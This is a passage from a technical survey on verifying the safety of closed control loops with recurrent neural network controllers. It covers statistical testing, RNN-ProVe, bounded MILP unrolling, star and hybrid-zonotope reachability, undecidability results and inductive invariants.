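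The network with the fading memory, which forgets a signal after 69 waits, is almost certain to pass. When the four letters are equally likely, a random word exposes this flaw with probability about 10⁻⁴⁵. But in a real tank, there may be hundreds of waits between the sensor firing in the evening and the next request to fill in the morning.

Short words can cause the same problem. Each ten-letter word has probability 0.3¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, so a network can wrongly accept 846 of the 59,049 ten-letter words and still keep its error probability below ε. One of them might be `f` `f` `h` `d` `f` `f` `h` `d` `h` `f`, which ends by filling a locked tank. If the plant's daily routine produces this sequence of events and requests, the gate fails every day.

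Random letters differ from runs because the plant and the controller produce the letters together. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) likewise observes that, when a controller plans ahead using a learned predictor, the states reached in the loop depend on the current controller and differ from those in data collected with another one. Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the test distribution should somehow take the network and the specification into account. Two of their three sources of test words do so, but this changes what a pass means. Words generated from the hypothesis follow a distribution that changes with each hypothesis. The search through words about which the network is uncertain does not draw independent samples, so the proof above does not cover it.

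Random words can also be uninformative. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) points out that if a network accepts almost everything or almost nothing, a very simple automaton agrees with it on nearly all random words. It is then hard to tell the two apart by sampling, even if they differ on the words that matter.

A bound on the mismatch would repair the guarantee. Let P be the test distribution and Q the distribution of the loop's runs, and suppose that Q(w) ≤ M · P(w) for every word w. Adding this up over the words in B gives

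Q(B) ≤ M · P(B) < Mε

If no run is more than M times as likely in the loop as in the test, the loop breaks the rule with probability below Mε. The tester can compensate for a large M by choosing a smaller ε and drawing more words.

For the tank, M is too large for the bound to be useful. If every run has at least 73 letters, words this long have probability 1 in the loop but only 0.00046 in the test. M is then at least 2,189, however varied the runs are, and Mε is about 1.09, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the tank instead produces the same ten-letter word every day, M is at least 1.7 million and Mε is about 847. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 1.3 billion random words, whereas testing all 59,049 words of that length would give a definite answer. For a fixed run of 100 letters, M is about 10⁵³.

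A gentler measure of mismatch does not help much. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) uses Hölder's inequality to replace the worst ratio between two distributions with a kind of average. In its simplest form, this gives

Q(B) ≤ √(Σ Q(w)²/P(w)) · √P(B)

This tolerates a few words with extreme ratios if they are rare in the loop. For the tank with one daily word, the bound falls from 847 to 29, which is still useless.

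### Sampling the loop itself

The mismatch disappears if the tester samples runs of the closed loop. The tester draws a starting state and disturbances as they would occur in use, lets the plant and the controller run together, and records whether the run breaks the rule. The method does not depend on the form of the controller, so a hidden state adds no difficulty, and the tester does not have to turn sensor readings into letters.

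*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) considers N independent runs, k of which enter a forbidden region, and describes the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If k = 0, the chance that this probability is below 1 − ε is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same expression as for words. So 15,202 safe runs again limit the failure probability to 0.0005, where failure now means that the closed loop enters the forbidden region. If one of those runs had failed, the limit would be about 0.00066 at the same confidence level.

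Another kind of guarantee needs fewer runs because it is weaker. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) gives each run a score and sorts the scores. After 1,999 test runs, a future run is equally likely to take any of the 2,000 places in the order. It therefore scores worse than every test run with probability at most 1/2,000, or 0.0005. This figure is an average over all the test sets the tester might have drawn. The guarantee from 15,202 runs is stronger because it limits how often the tester draws a misleading set.

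Counting failures also ignores how close the safe runs came to failing. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) measure the smallest margin in each run, such as the closest a model racing car comes to a wall. From many runs, they calculate risk measures, such as the average margin in the worst few per cent of cases, with an upper limit on the risk that holds with high confidence. Suppose two controllers never crash in a thousand runs, but one stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls and the other sometimes comes within 2 centimetres. Their failure counts are the same, but the margins show that the first leaves the car more room to slide if the floor is slippery.

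All these guarantees apply to runs of the length the tester sampled. Suppose each run lasts a day and the daily failure probability is 0.0005. If the days are independent, the tank has an 84% chance of failing at least once in ten years. The guarantee for a single day is correct, but an operator who wants ten safe years needs a much smaller ε.

Sampling 15,202 real days would take more than 41 years, so testers run the loop in a simulator. This introduces another mismatch, between the simulator and the plant. Cleaveland and colleagues bound the resulting increase in risk by how far the two systems' trajectories can diverge. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead assume a limit on a statistical distance between the two distributions of trajectories.

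A guarantee that relies on such a limit is weaker for the plant than for the simulator. Total variation, a common distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is at most 0.01, a failure probability of 0.0005 in the simulator guarantees only that the probability in the plant is at most 0.0105, which is 21 times as high, and more simulation cannot lower this bound much. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that a given shift between the distributions also limits which failure probabilities a given amount of data can support.

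### Sampling the controller's memory

Sampling whole runs is an inefficient way to study one dangerous moment. If a robot rarely reaches a particular corner, most runs won't show how it behaves there. With a recurrent controller, the robot's behaviour in that corner also depends on the controller's hidden state when the robot arrives. Marzari and Marchesini address this with RNN-ProVe, a method for policies (controllers trained by trial and error) with a recurrent network. For a chosen situation, it estimates the share of possible hidden states that lead to a bad action.

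In the first test task, a robot on a grid has to reach the opposite corner without hitting an obstacle, and it sees only the neighbouring cells. The robot can reach a given cell by many routes, and each may leave the policy in a different hidden state. A hidden state is feasible for a cell if the policy can produce a history that ends in that cell with that hidden state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the set of feasible states as highly structured and dependent on the policy, which is why intervals fit it poorly.

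The proof that measuring the exact share of bad states is #P-hard starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. A known construction turns the formula into a feed-forward network with n inputs between 0 and 1, whose output is positive exactly when the inputs correspond to a solution. Measuring the volume of those inputs is therefore equivalent to counting the formula's solutions. When the observation is fixed, one step of a recurrent policy is an ordinary feed-forward network with the hidden state as its only input, so measuring the exact share of bad hidden states is at least as hard as counting solutions.

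RNN-ProVe settles for an estimate, in three stages:

1. While the policy trains, the program records which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. It trains a second network, the classifier, to judge whether a hidden state is feasible in a given situation.
3. For the situation of interest, it draws hidden states at random from the whole range, keeps those that the classifier calls feasible, and runs the policy on each. The estimate is the share that leads to a bad action.

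The stated error margin is the sum of three terms: the classifier's error rate on held-out data, an allowance for measuring that rate on a finite sample, and an allowance for the finite number of hidden states in the last stage. Hoeffding's inequality gives the two allowances. For example, if the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and each allowance is 2%, the margin is 5%. At 99.9% confidence, each 2% allowance requires about 10,400 samples.

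Marzari and Marchesini tested ten policies per task, with hidden states of 4 to 32 numbers. In the second task, two robots have to push a box together, and a violation occurs when a robot standing in front of the box does not push. The table gives the results for a million random draws at 99% confidence. The exact method is an existing verifier that they adapted for comparison, and the last column shows results without the classifier.

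| Task | Estimated share of bad states | Error margin | Exact method | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1.42% | 1.0% | 1.44% | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 13.37% | 1.05% | 13.01% | 21.24% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 0.79% | 2.61% | none in 45 minutes | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 1.18% | 1.76% | not applicable | not tested |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 1.73% | 2.12% | not applicable | not tested |

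Once the classifier was ready, each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, while the exact method took almost four minutes on the smallest grid and over 17 minutes on the next. The last column shows how much impossible hidden states distort the answer. On the smallest grid, they make the policy look about 17 times worse than it is.

The result for the 8 × 8 grid is the most useful. These policies had done well in training, yet more than a tenth of the hidden states led to an action that ends in a collision. A map of the grid showed that the failures clustered in certain cells near obstacles, so an engineer would know where to train further. In the last three rows, the margin of error is larger than the estimate. The true share for the 16 × 16 grid could be anywhere from zero to more than 3%, which is too imprecise to support a claim of safety.

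The guarantee also has the kind of gap that affects random words. Marzari and Marchesini measure the classifier's error rate on held-out data from training, but the estimator applies the classifier to hidden states drawn at random from the whole range, where the error rate could be higher. The difference is probably large in these tasks. The grids and observations are finite, so the feasible hidden states are isolated points, and a random draw practically never hits one. The classifier nevertheless accepted 11% to 13% of the draws in the navigation tasks, so it must also accept states that merely resemble feasible ones.

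Even if the two distributions were the same, the margin could be too small. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time and accepted only 12.7% of the draws. If all its errors fell among the accepted draws, they would make up about 13% of them, and the estimate could be off by that much instead of 2.61%. The close agreement on the 4 × 4 grid suggests that the actual error is often far smaller, but that is the only task on which Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible states exactly and make the comparison.

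The estimator gives equal weight to every hidden state that the classifier accepts, but the loop may produce some of them constantly and others almost never, so the share of bad states does not measure how often the system fails. A policy with 13% bad states might collide on every trip or on one trip in a million. Sampling whole runs can estimate that frequency, while RNN-ProVe is better suited to finding situations in which the policy's memory can cause it to choose a bad action.

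A statistical pass still cannot rule out very rare failures. Marzari and Marchesini note that the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. A million draws take only a few hundredths of a second, though, so the main obstacle is the classifier's own error rate, which is part of the margin and does not shrink with more draws. With the classifier for the 16 × 16 grid, the margin can never fall below 1.64%, more than thirty times the 0.05% that Khmelnitsky and colleagues required of their networks.

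## Verifying the whole loop for a fixed number of steps

A verifier can rule out even the rare failures that sampling misses if it checks only runs of a fixed length. It encodes the plant, the sensor and the recurrent controller over those steps as one system of linear formulas with some yes/no choices. A solver then either proves that no run of that length breaks the rule or returns one that does. This approach needs no contract or finite alphabet, because it works directly with real-valued readings and hidden states, but the solver's work grows quickly with each added step.

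### The agent and its environment

Akintunde and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind for recurrent controllers. Their environment, which plays the part of the plant and its sensor, has four components:

- a set S of states
- a set O of observations
- an observation function o, which gives the observation o(x) that the controller receives in state x
- a transition function t, which gives the next state t(x, a) after action a in state x

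The agent is an RNN with ReLU units that computes the function act introduced earlier, from observation histories to actions. A set I of initial states completes the closed loop. From an initial state x₀, the run continues with

x₁ = t(x₀, act(o(x₀)))

x₂ = t(x₁, act(o(x₀), o(x₁)))

and so on, so each action depends on one more observation than the last. The initial state again determines the whole run, but I usually contains infinitely many states, and a simulation can try only some of them.

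The rules take two forms. XᵏC means that condition C holds after exactly k steps, and C₁ U^≤k C₂ is the deadline formula described earlier. Because XᵏC covers only one step, showing that a pendulum stays upright throughout ten steps takes a separate check for each step. A condition can join linear comparisons with "or" but not with "and", because the procedure negates the condition and the result must be a plain list of inequalities. This restriction is minor, since an engineer who wants two conditions to hold at step k can check each one separately.

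### Unrolling the network

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. Unrolling it for a fixed number of steps n means writing out the n applications as successive layers of a feed-forward network that receives all n observations at once. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every input sequence of length n, so any verifier for feed-forward networks can check it.

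The third observation plays no part until the third layer, so the first two layers have to carry it along. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways to do this. In the first, Input on Start, the first layer multiplies every observation by the input weights, and later layers carry the results. In the second, Input on Demand, the layers carry the raw observations, and each is multiplied by the input weights only when its turn comes. (The carrying nodes must skip the ReLU in both forms, or they would erase negative values.)

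The two forms compute the same function but differ in size. Suppose each observation has two numbers and the hidden state has 16, as in the pendulum test below. Over eight steps, the layers carry 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 observations in total. This takes 56 numbers if the observations are raw, but 448 if the network has already multiplied them by the input weights.

### Linear constraints with switches

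The next stage turns the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are switches that can only be 0 or 1. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLU units need switches. Suppose a unit computes y = max(0, x), and x is known to lie between −3 and 2. With a switch δ, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

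- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ 2δ
- y ≤ x + 3(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and the first line then requires x ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the third line forces y to be 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. Each value of δ therefore selects one of the two linear pieces of the ReLU. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, discussed below, gives a shorter version with the equation y = δx, which is not linear because it multiplies two variables.

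For feed-forward networks, *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) had already linked questions about reachable outputs to linear programs of this kind. It found that running time depended strongly on the number of variables, especially switches, and it listed recurrent networks as future work. N switches have 2ᴺ combinations. A good solver discards most of them in large groups, but in the worst case it may have to examine nearly all of them.

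The plant must also be piecewise linear. A pendulum's motion involves a sine, so Akintunde and colleagues replaced its equations with a feed-forward ReLU network that approximates them, and the resulting proofs apply to this approximation.

To check XᵏC, the program combines the constraints for the initial states, the sensor, the controller and the plant over k steps, and adds the negation of C at the end. If the constraints have no solution, every run satisfies the rule. Otherwise, any solution is a counterexample that includes the initial state and every action.

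Checking a deadline takes several solver queries. Suppose a cart should reach a station within 50 steps and stay below a speed limit until then. At each step, the solver searches for a run in which the cart has not yet arrived. If there is none, the rule holds. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the cart is breaking the speed limit in any such run, which would violate the rule. If not, the procedure moves on to the next step. If the cart still has not arrived in some run at step 50, the procedure reports a violation.

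For the piecewise-linear model and a fixed number of steps, the procedure is sound and complete.

### The pendulum test

Akintunde and colleagues built a tool called RNSVerify and tested it on the pendulum controller mentioned earlier, an RNN with 16 hidden units that had to keep a simulated pendulum upright by pushing with a force of either −1 or 1. The pendulum started between upright and π/64 radians to the right, at rest or moving right at up to 0.3 radians per second. After n steps, it had to lean less than ε to the left (θ > −ε, where θ is its angle).

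For n = 3 and ε = π/70, about 0.045 radians, the solver found a counterexample. The pendulum starts upright and at rest, the controller pushes left three times, and the pendulum ends at −0.046 radians, falling left at 0.472 radians per second. The controller never pushes it back. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the network and verifying it again.

The running times for ε = π/10 (about 0.314 radians) show how much the form of unrolling can affect speed. The second column gives the pendulum's angle if it starts upright and at rest and the controller pushes left at every step, calculated from the benchmark's standard equations.

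| Steps | Angle under constant left push | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.079 | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 | −0.123 | 20.6 s | 10.0 s |
| 6 | −0.178 | 74.0 s | 14.0 s |
| 7 | −0.248 | 54.3 s | 31.9 s |
| 8 | −0.334 | 693.2 s | 0.69 s |

Input on Demand was a thousand times faster at step 8, but the second column suggests that this compares how quickly the solver found a failure. Constant pushing to the left is the worst case for any controller, because a start further right, or a single push to the right, leaves the pendulum further right at every later step. This worst case stays within the limit of 0.314 up to step 7 and crosses it at step 8. The solve time with Input on Demand drops sharply at the same step, probably because a counterexample now exists and the solver finds it quickly. For the other three values of ε, the time also drops at the first step where a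 constant push crosses the limit.

Input on Demand was between 1.7 and 5.3 times faster on the proofs from step 5 to step 7, but sometimes slightly slower at two and three steps.

Eight steps of this simulation last 0.4 seconds. Up to step 7, no controller with these two forces could have broken the rule for ε = π/10, even in the worst case, so the proofs are correct but give no evidence that this network can balance a pendulum. The test does show that the solver can handle a recurrent network in a loop and find real faults.

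### Why the program grows so fast

The method of Akintunde and colleagues computes the action at step 8 with an unrolled network of eight layers, the action at step 7 with a separate network of seven layers, and so on. The program therefore computes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 hidden states, although the run has only eight. By step 8, it has 11,130 variables with Input on Start and 4,970 with Input on Demand, compared with 273 for a single step. In both forms, the number of variables grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps.

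In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti avoid this repetition by treating the hidden state as part of the system's state. A single function e takes the plant state x and the hidden state h to their successors:

(xₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) = e(xₜ, hₜ)

The program for t steps is the program for t − 1 steps plus one more copy of e, so its size grows in proportion to t. This encoding, called the recursive program, is still exact and extends an earlier encoding by Hosseini and Lomuscio.

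The recursive program can also start from any set of plant states and hidden states that linear constraints can describe, including states the loop might be in partway through a run. The 2019 method, by contrast, always starts with a hidden state of zero and rebuilds the memory from the complete history.

Hosseini and colleagues also allow an uncertain environment, in which the transition function returns a set of possible next states. A proof then covers, for example, every sequence of gusts within stated limits. Several agents can act at once, and rules can contain nested time conditions. A rule with deadlines expands into a finite combination of statements that a linear inequality holds at a given step, so an algorithm can always determine whether the rule holds. The paper also covers rules without deadlines, which need further arguments.

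### Bounds that forget, and switches that disappear

The recursive program has fewer variables, but it still needs a switch for every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative. Hosseini and colleagues therefore begin with bound propagation through time, which takes less computation. It stores a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the plant state and hidden state, and passes these intervals through e one step at a time. The resulting bounds over-approximate the states the system can reach, so the rule holds if every state within them satisfies it. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the states that break the rule may never occur.

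Their small example, whose weights appear in the published version of the paper, shows how the bounds can become too loose. At each step the network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. It computes

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

zₜ = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

with z₀ = 0. The rule is that z should be at most 2 after three steps.

The intervals give y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ lies between −2 and 1. This gives the bound z ≤ t after t steps. At step 3 the bound is z ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove the rule.

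The true value of z is always 0. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is 0 and the difference is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so z never rises above its starting value. The intervals are too wide because they treat y₁ and y₂ as independent. Reaching the bound of 1 at the first step requires y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, but y₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The same error occurs at every step, and the recurrence adds these errors together.

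The recursive program proves the rule because it keeps the connection between y₁ and y₂, which both refer to the same x₁ and x₂. The failed intervals still show that x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the ReLU in y₂ never changes its input, and the program can replace it with the plain sum. Hosseini and colleagues call this use of the bounds adaptive splitting. A ReLU whose input is never positive becomes the constant 0, and one whose input is never negative becomes the identity. Over three steps, the example has nine ReLUs, and replacing three of them reduces the number of on/off combinations from 512 to 64.

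### How far the solver gets

To compare the methods, Hosseini and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags in wind. At each step, the controller receives the craft's position and angle and whether each leg touches the ground, and it fires one of three engines or none. It was an RNN with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The rule was that the craft should tilt less than ε after t steps, and each query had a limit of 10,000 seconds. These are the times in seconds for ε = π/30:

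| Steps | Method of Akintunde and colleagues | Recursive program alone | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement over the 2019 method comes from the recursive program, which is already more than 100 times faster at step 5. The 2019 method finishes none of the queries from step 6 onward. Interval bounds alone settle 7 of the 30 combinations of t and ε almost instantly, all within the first three steps.

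Hosseini and colleagues report that adaptive splitting adds a further speedup of around an order of magnitude on longer runs, but the speedup in their reported times is smaller. The full method is 3.5 to 4 times faster than the recursive program alone at step 10, and 1.3 to 3.3 times faster between steps 4 and 9. This speedup is still worthwhile because the bounds take almost no computation.

Between steps 7 and 10, the full method's running time grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step. If that continued, the running time would reach the limit at around step 17. Lunar Lander simulates 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover 0.2 seconds of a landing that takes hundreds of steps. In a slower plant, the same number of steps covers more time, but memory faults can also appear later. The tank network that forgets a signal after 69 waits takes 71 events to go wrong, so checking the first ten events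 cannot reveal the fault.

Another experiment involved two or four agents that had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight units, and each agent could start anywhere in a square. One rule required the first agent to reach a landmark and stay there, and another required it to keep returning to a landmark. The longest deadline was nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the deadline.

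The verdicts for this experiment can't be right as printed. According to the formulas, the agent always settles at a landmark but does not always keep returning to one. Yet an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the second rule, with or without these deadlines. The text describes the two rules in the opposite order from the formulas, so Hosseini and colleagues probably swapped the labels. If so, the agents keep returning to a landmark without reliably staying there, which is possible.

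### Following sets instead of asking questions

A solver query checks one rule at one step. Other methods compute the reachable set, which shows an engineer where the system might be and can be used to check several rules.

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) verifies recurrent networks for a fixed number of steps, but without a plant. A star set contains every point that equals a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Multiplying a star by a matrix or adding two stars gives another star. A ReLU whose input can have either sign splits a star into one part where the value stays the same and another where it becomes 0. The method applies the network to stars one step at a time, so it doesn't need to build an unrolled network.

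With this method, the amount of computation depends on the number of stars. Tran and colleagues tested a small speaker-recognition network on 25 inputs to see whether changing the input numbers by up to 0.01 could change the recognised speaker. Over 20 steps, their exact method was about ten times faster than RNSVerify on average. Many inputs needed only one star at every step. For the hardest input, the count rose from 3 stars at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, and the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. These counts are every fifth Fibonacci number, so they grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step.

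Because their method is exact, Tran and colleagues could also use it to check RnnVerify, a tool that avoids following each step separately. RnnVerify had reported that this network was robust for all 25 inputs, but they found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. When they allowed changes of up to 1 instead of 0.01, RnnVerify still reported robustness for every input, which suggests that its answers on this network were unreliable.

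In the speaker test, the change to the input at one step doesn't depend on earlier changes. The method can therefore combine every possible hidden state with every possible input by adding the two stars, and the result is exact. But in a closed loop, the next reading depends on the previous actions, which depend on the hidden state. Combining every hidden state with every reading would include pairs that no run produces, as the intervals did for y₁ and y₂.

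### Hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and Xu keep the matching pairs together by using hybrid zonotopes. A point in such a set has the form

c + G₁ξ + G₂β

where c is a fixed centre and G₁ and G₂ are fixed matrices. The entries of ξ are sliders that can take any value from −1 to 1, and the entries of β are switches that must be −1 or 1. Linear equations can tie sliders and switches together. In one dimension, for example, 2β + ξ describes two separate intervals, from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Each setting of the switches gives one flat-sided piece, so a set with nine switches can represent up to 512 pieces without listing them.

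The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight segments, so a hybrid zonotope with one switch can describe it exactly. As the sets pass through the network, they keep the sliders and switches from earlier layers and steps. When a layer combines its previous hidden state with a new input, the two sets share these sliders and switches, so each hidden state is paired only with inputs that come from the same initial state.

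The method's main result is a set of pairs (x₁, xₜ), each containing an initial state and the state that follows from it at step t. Both forward and backward reachable sets can be found from these pairs. Suppose a loop halves its state at every step and starts between 0 and 8, so that x₃ = x₁/4. The pairs whose first entry is between 4 and 8 have second entries between 1 and 2, and these second entries form the forward reachable set from those initial states. The pairs with x₃ ≥ 1.5 have first entries between 6 and 8, and these first entries form the backward reachable set. If the states with x₃ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe, the backward reachable set contains every initial state that leads to an unsafe state at step 3.

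Forward analysis usually takes less computation than backward analysis to prove safety, because the set of initial states is smaller than the full range of states. Zhang and Xu recommend backward analysis after a proof fails, since it describes all the dangerous starting points instead of returning a single counterexample.

### Choosing where to be exact

The method does not unroll the network, but it still accumulates switches. At every step, it adds one switch, four sliders and three equations for each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input range includes both signs. Zhang and Xu identify these ReLUs by computing input ranges with CROWN, a fast method that encloses a network's values between linear functions. The other ReLUs need no switch, as in adaptive splitting.

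To limit the growth, the user sets a maximum number of switches. An unstable ReLU without a switch is approximated by a triangle that contains both segments of its graph and the area between them. If the input ranges from a negative α to a positive β, the triangle has area −αβ/2. Zhang and Xu rank the unstable ReLUs of all layers and steps by this area and give switches to those with the largest areas. For instance, an input range from −1 to 1 gives an area of 0.5 and a range from −0.1 to 2 gives 0.1, so the first ReLU would get a switch before the second.

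The computed set always contains the true one, and it shrinks as the limit rises. Once every unstable ReLU has a switch, the set is exact. Whatever the limit, the system is safe at a given step if the computed set avoids the unsafe region, but an overlap may be a false alarm unless the set is exact. Zhang and Xu compute the reachable set at step 5 under five different limits for a ten-unit network that imitates a simple moving mass and its controller. The set becomes visibly tighter with each increase in the limit.

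The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. The controller is an RNN with eight hidden units, trained to imitate a controller that plans ahead at every step. A second RNN, with four hidden units, models the carts, so the analysis is exact for the two networks but not for the physical system. The initial positions vary by 0.5 and the velocities by 0.25. The analysis covers five states, 0.1 seconds apart.

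There are three unstable ReLUs by the second state, five by the third, six by the fourth and nine by the fifth. Nine switches are therefore enough to compute every set exactly, and Zhang and Xu compare these exact sets with the looser ones that two switches give. They also choose a small unsafe region, compute all the initial states that lead into it at the fifth state, and trace the sets of states that those runs pass through.

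Nine is small compared with the at least 48 ReLU values that the two networks compute over this time, partly because the initial states lie close together. A wider range of initial states, a larger network or a longer run would leave more ReLUs unstable. To test for safety, the method then has to solve a mixed-integer program for each state after the first, and that program includes every switch in the set. Zhang and Xu report no running times, so their example shows that exact sets are possible for a small loop, but not whether the method is faster than the recursive program.

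## Proving safety for runs of any length

A proof for ten steps doesn't rule out a violation at the eleventh, and the first violation can come arbitrarily late. The tank network with the fading memory fails after 69 waits, and with a decay factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99 it would fail only after 693. Proving safety for runs of any length therefore requires an argument that covers every step at once, like the induction in the contract proofs for the following car and the wind controller. Such arguments exist for many loops, but no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it is safe.

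### Why no algorithm settles every loop

The reachability problem is to decide whether a loop can ever get from a set of initial states to a set of target states. If the target states are the unsafe ones, a "no" answer proves the loop is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that no algorithm can solve this problem for every loop, even if the loops are limited to those with a feed-forward ReLU network as the controller and a plant that merely copies the command into its state.

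Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the program. These instructions are enough to carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every two-counter machine whether it will stop.

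The plant's state holds three numbers: the current line p and the counters c and d. For each line ℓ, the network computes a detector

a = max(0, max(0, p − ℓ + 1) − 2·max(0, p − ℓ))

which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 if p is any other whole number. If line ℓ adds 1 to c, the network adds a to both c and p, which changes nothing unless line ℓ is the current one. If line ℓ jumps to line j when c is zero, the new line number is

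p + a + (j − ℓ − 1)·max(0, a − c)

When line ℓ is current and c is 0, this equals j. When c is at least 1, the last term is 0 and the program moves to the next line. Each trip around the loop performs one instruction, so the loop reaches the last line exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine which machines stop, and no algorithm can do that.

The network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and a single initial state. One hidden layer is also enough if the network has more inputs and outputs, because it can spread the computation of one pass through the deeper network over seven iterations of the control loop. The controller has no memory, so the plant provides it by returning the network's last output as its next input.

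*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* contains a similar proof for agents with memory. The environment again passes the action straight back. Earlier work had shown that a recurrent network can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can always decide whether the network's first output will ever exceed a given threshold. Hosseini and colleagues also found a mistake in a 2022 proof for memoryless agents that one of them, Lomuscio, had co-written. That proof built a step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because ReLU networks can only compute continuous functions. The detector above avoids this problem because it only has to be correct at whole numbers.

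For many plants, an algorithm can still find safety violations, although no method can confirm the safety of every safe loop. Schilling and Zimmermann write real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and use automata that read such strings. If such an automaton can describe the plant, an algorithm can check exactly whether a target state is reachable after one step, then after two, and so on. This works for plants that switch between several linear modes, which can model adaptive cruise control. The search eventually finds any violation, but it never ends on a safe loop.

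### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, studied which restrictions help. State space models are a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, an architecture used for language models. Each layer updates its hidden state by

hₜ = A(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ)

where the matrix A and the vector u may depend on the current input xₜ but not on the hidden state. In a diagonal model, each entry of the hidden state is multiplied by its own factor and does not affect the others. The question is whether the model accepts any word at all, which is the emptiness problem that Bollig covers for RNNs.

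| Restriction on a diagonal model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Bits per number grow with the logarithm of the word's length | undecidable |
| Words have at most n letters | NP-complete |
| Bits per number are fixed | PSPACE-complete |

The undecidability proof again uses counter machines. The input word is a record of a machine's run, and the model keeps a running total for each counter and checks each entry. After n steps a counter is at most n, which takes about log n bits to store, so the problem remains undecidable under the second restriction.

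For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed word quickly, but every known method may take exponential time to find one. Here, n itself counts toward the size of the problem. If n is instead written as a decimal number, a few digits can allow words with millions of letters, and the problem becomes at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The hardest problems that can be solved with that much memory are called PSPACE-complete.

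With a fixed number of bits, the model has finitely many internal states, so the loop-cutting argument for finite automata applies. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number accepts any word, it accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) letters. For one layer with 16 numbers of 32 bits, this bound is 2^1024 letters. A search for such a word needs little memory, since it can build the word letter by letter and store only the current state and a 1,024-bit counter, but it may never finish in practice.

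Every deployed controller has a fixed number of bits, so this restriction is realistic for the network, but it does not cover the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that reachability is undecidable for some plants even without a controller.

### Sets that the loop never leaves

These results exclude a method that always gives an answer, but one can still prove that a particular loop is safe. The usual proof relies on an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. For a recurrent controller, the set I has to consist of pairs (x, h) of a plant state and a hidden state. With e as the function that takes each pair to its successors, I must meet two conditions:

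- I contains every initial pair.
- e(I) ⊆ I, so one step from any pair in I leads to another pair in I.

By induction, no run ever leaves I. If every plant state in I also obeys the rule, the loop obeys it forever.

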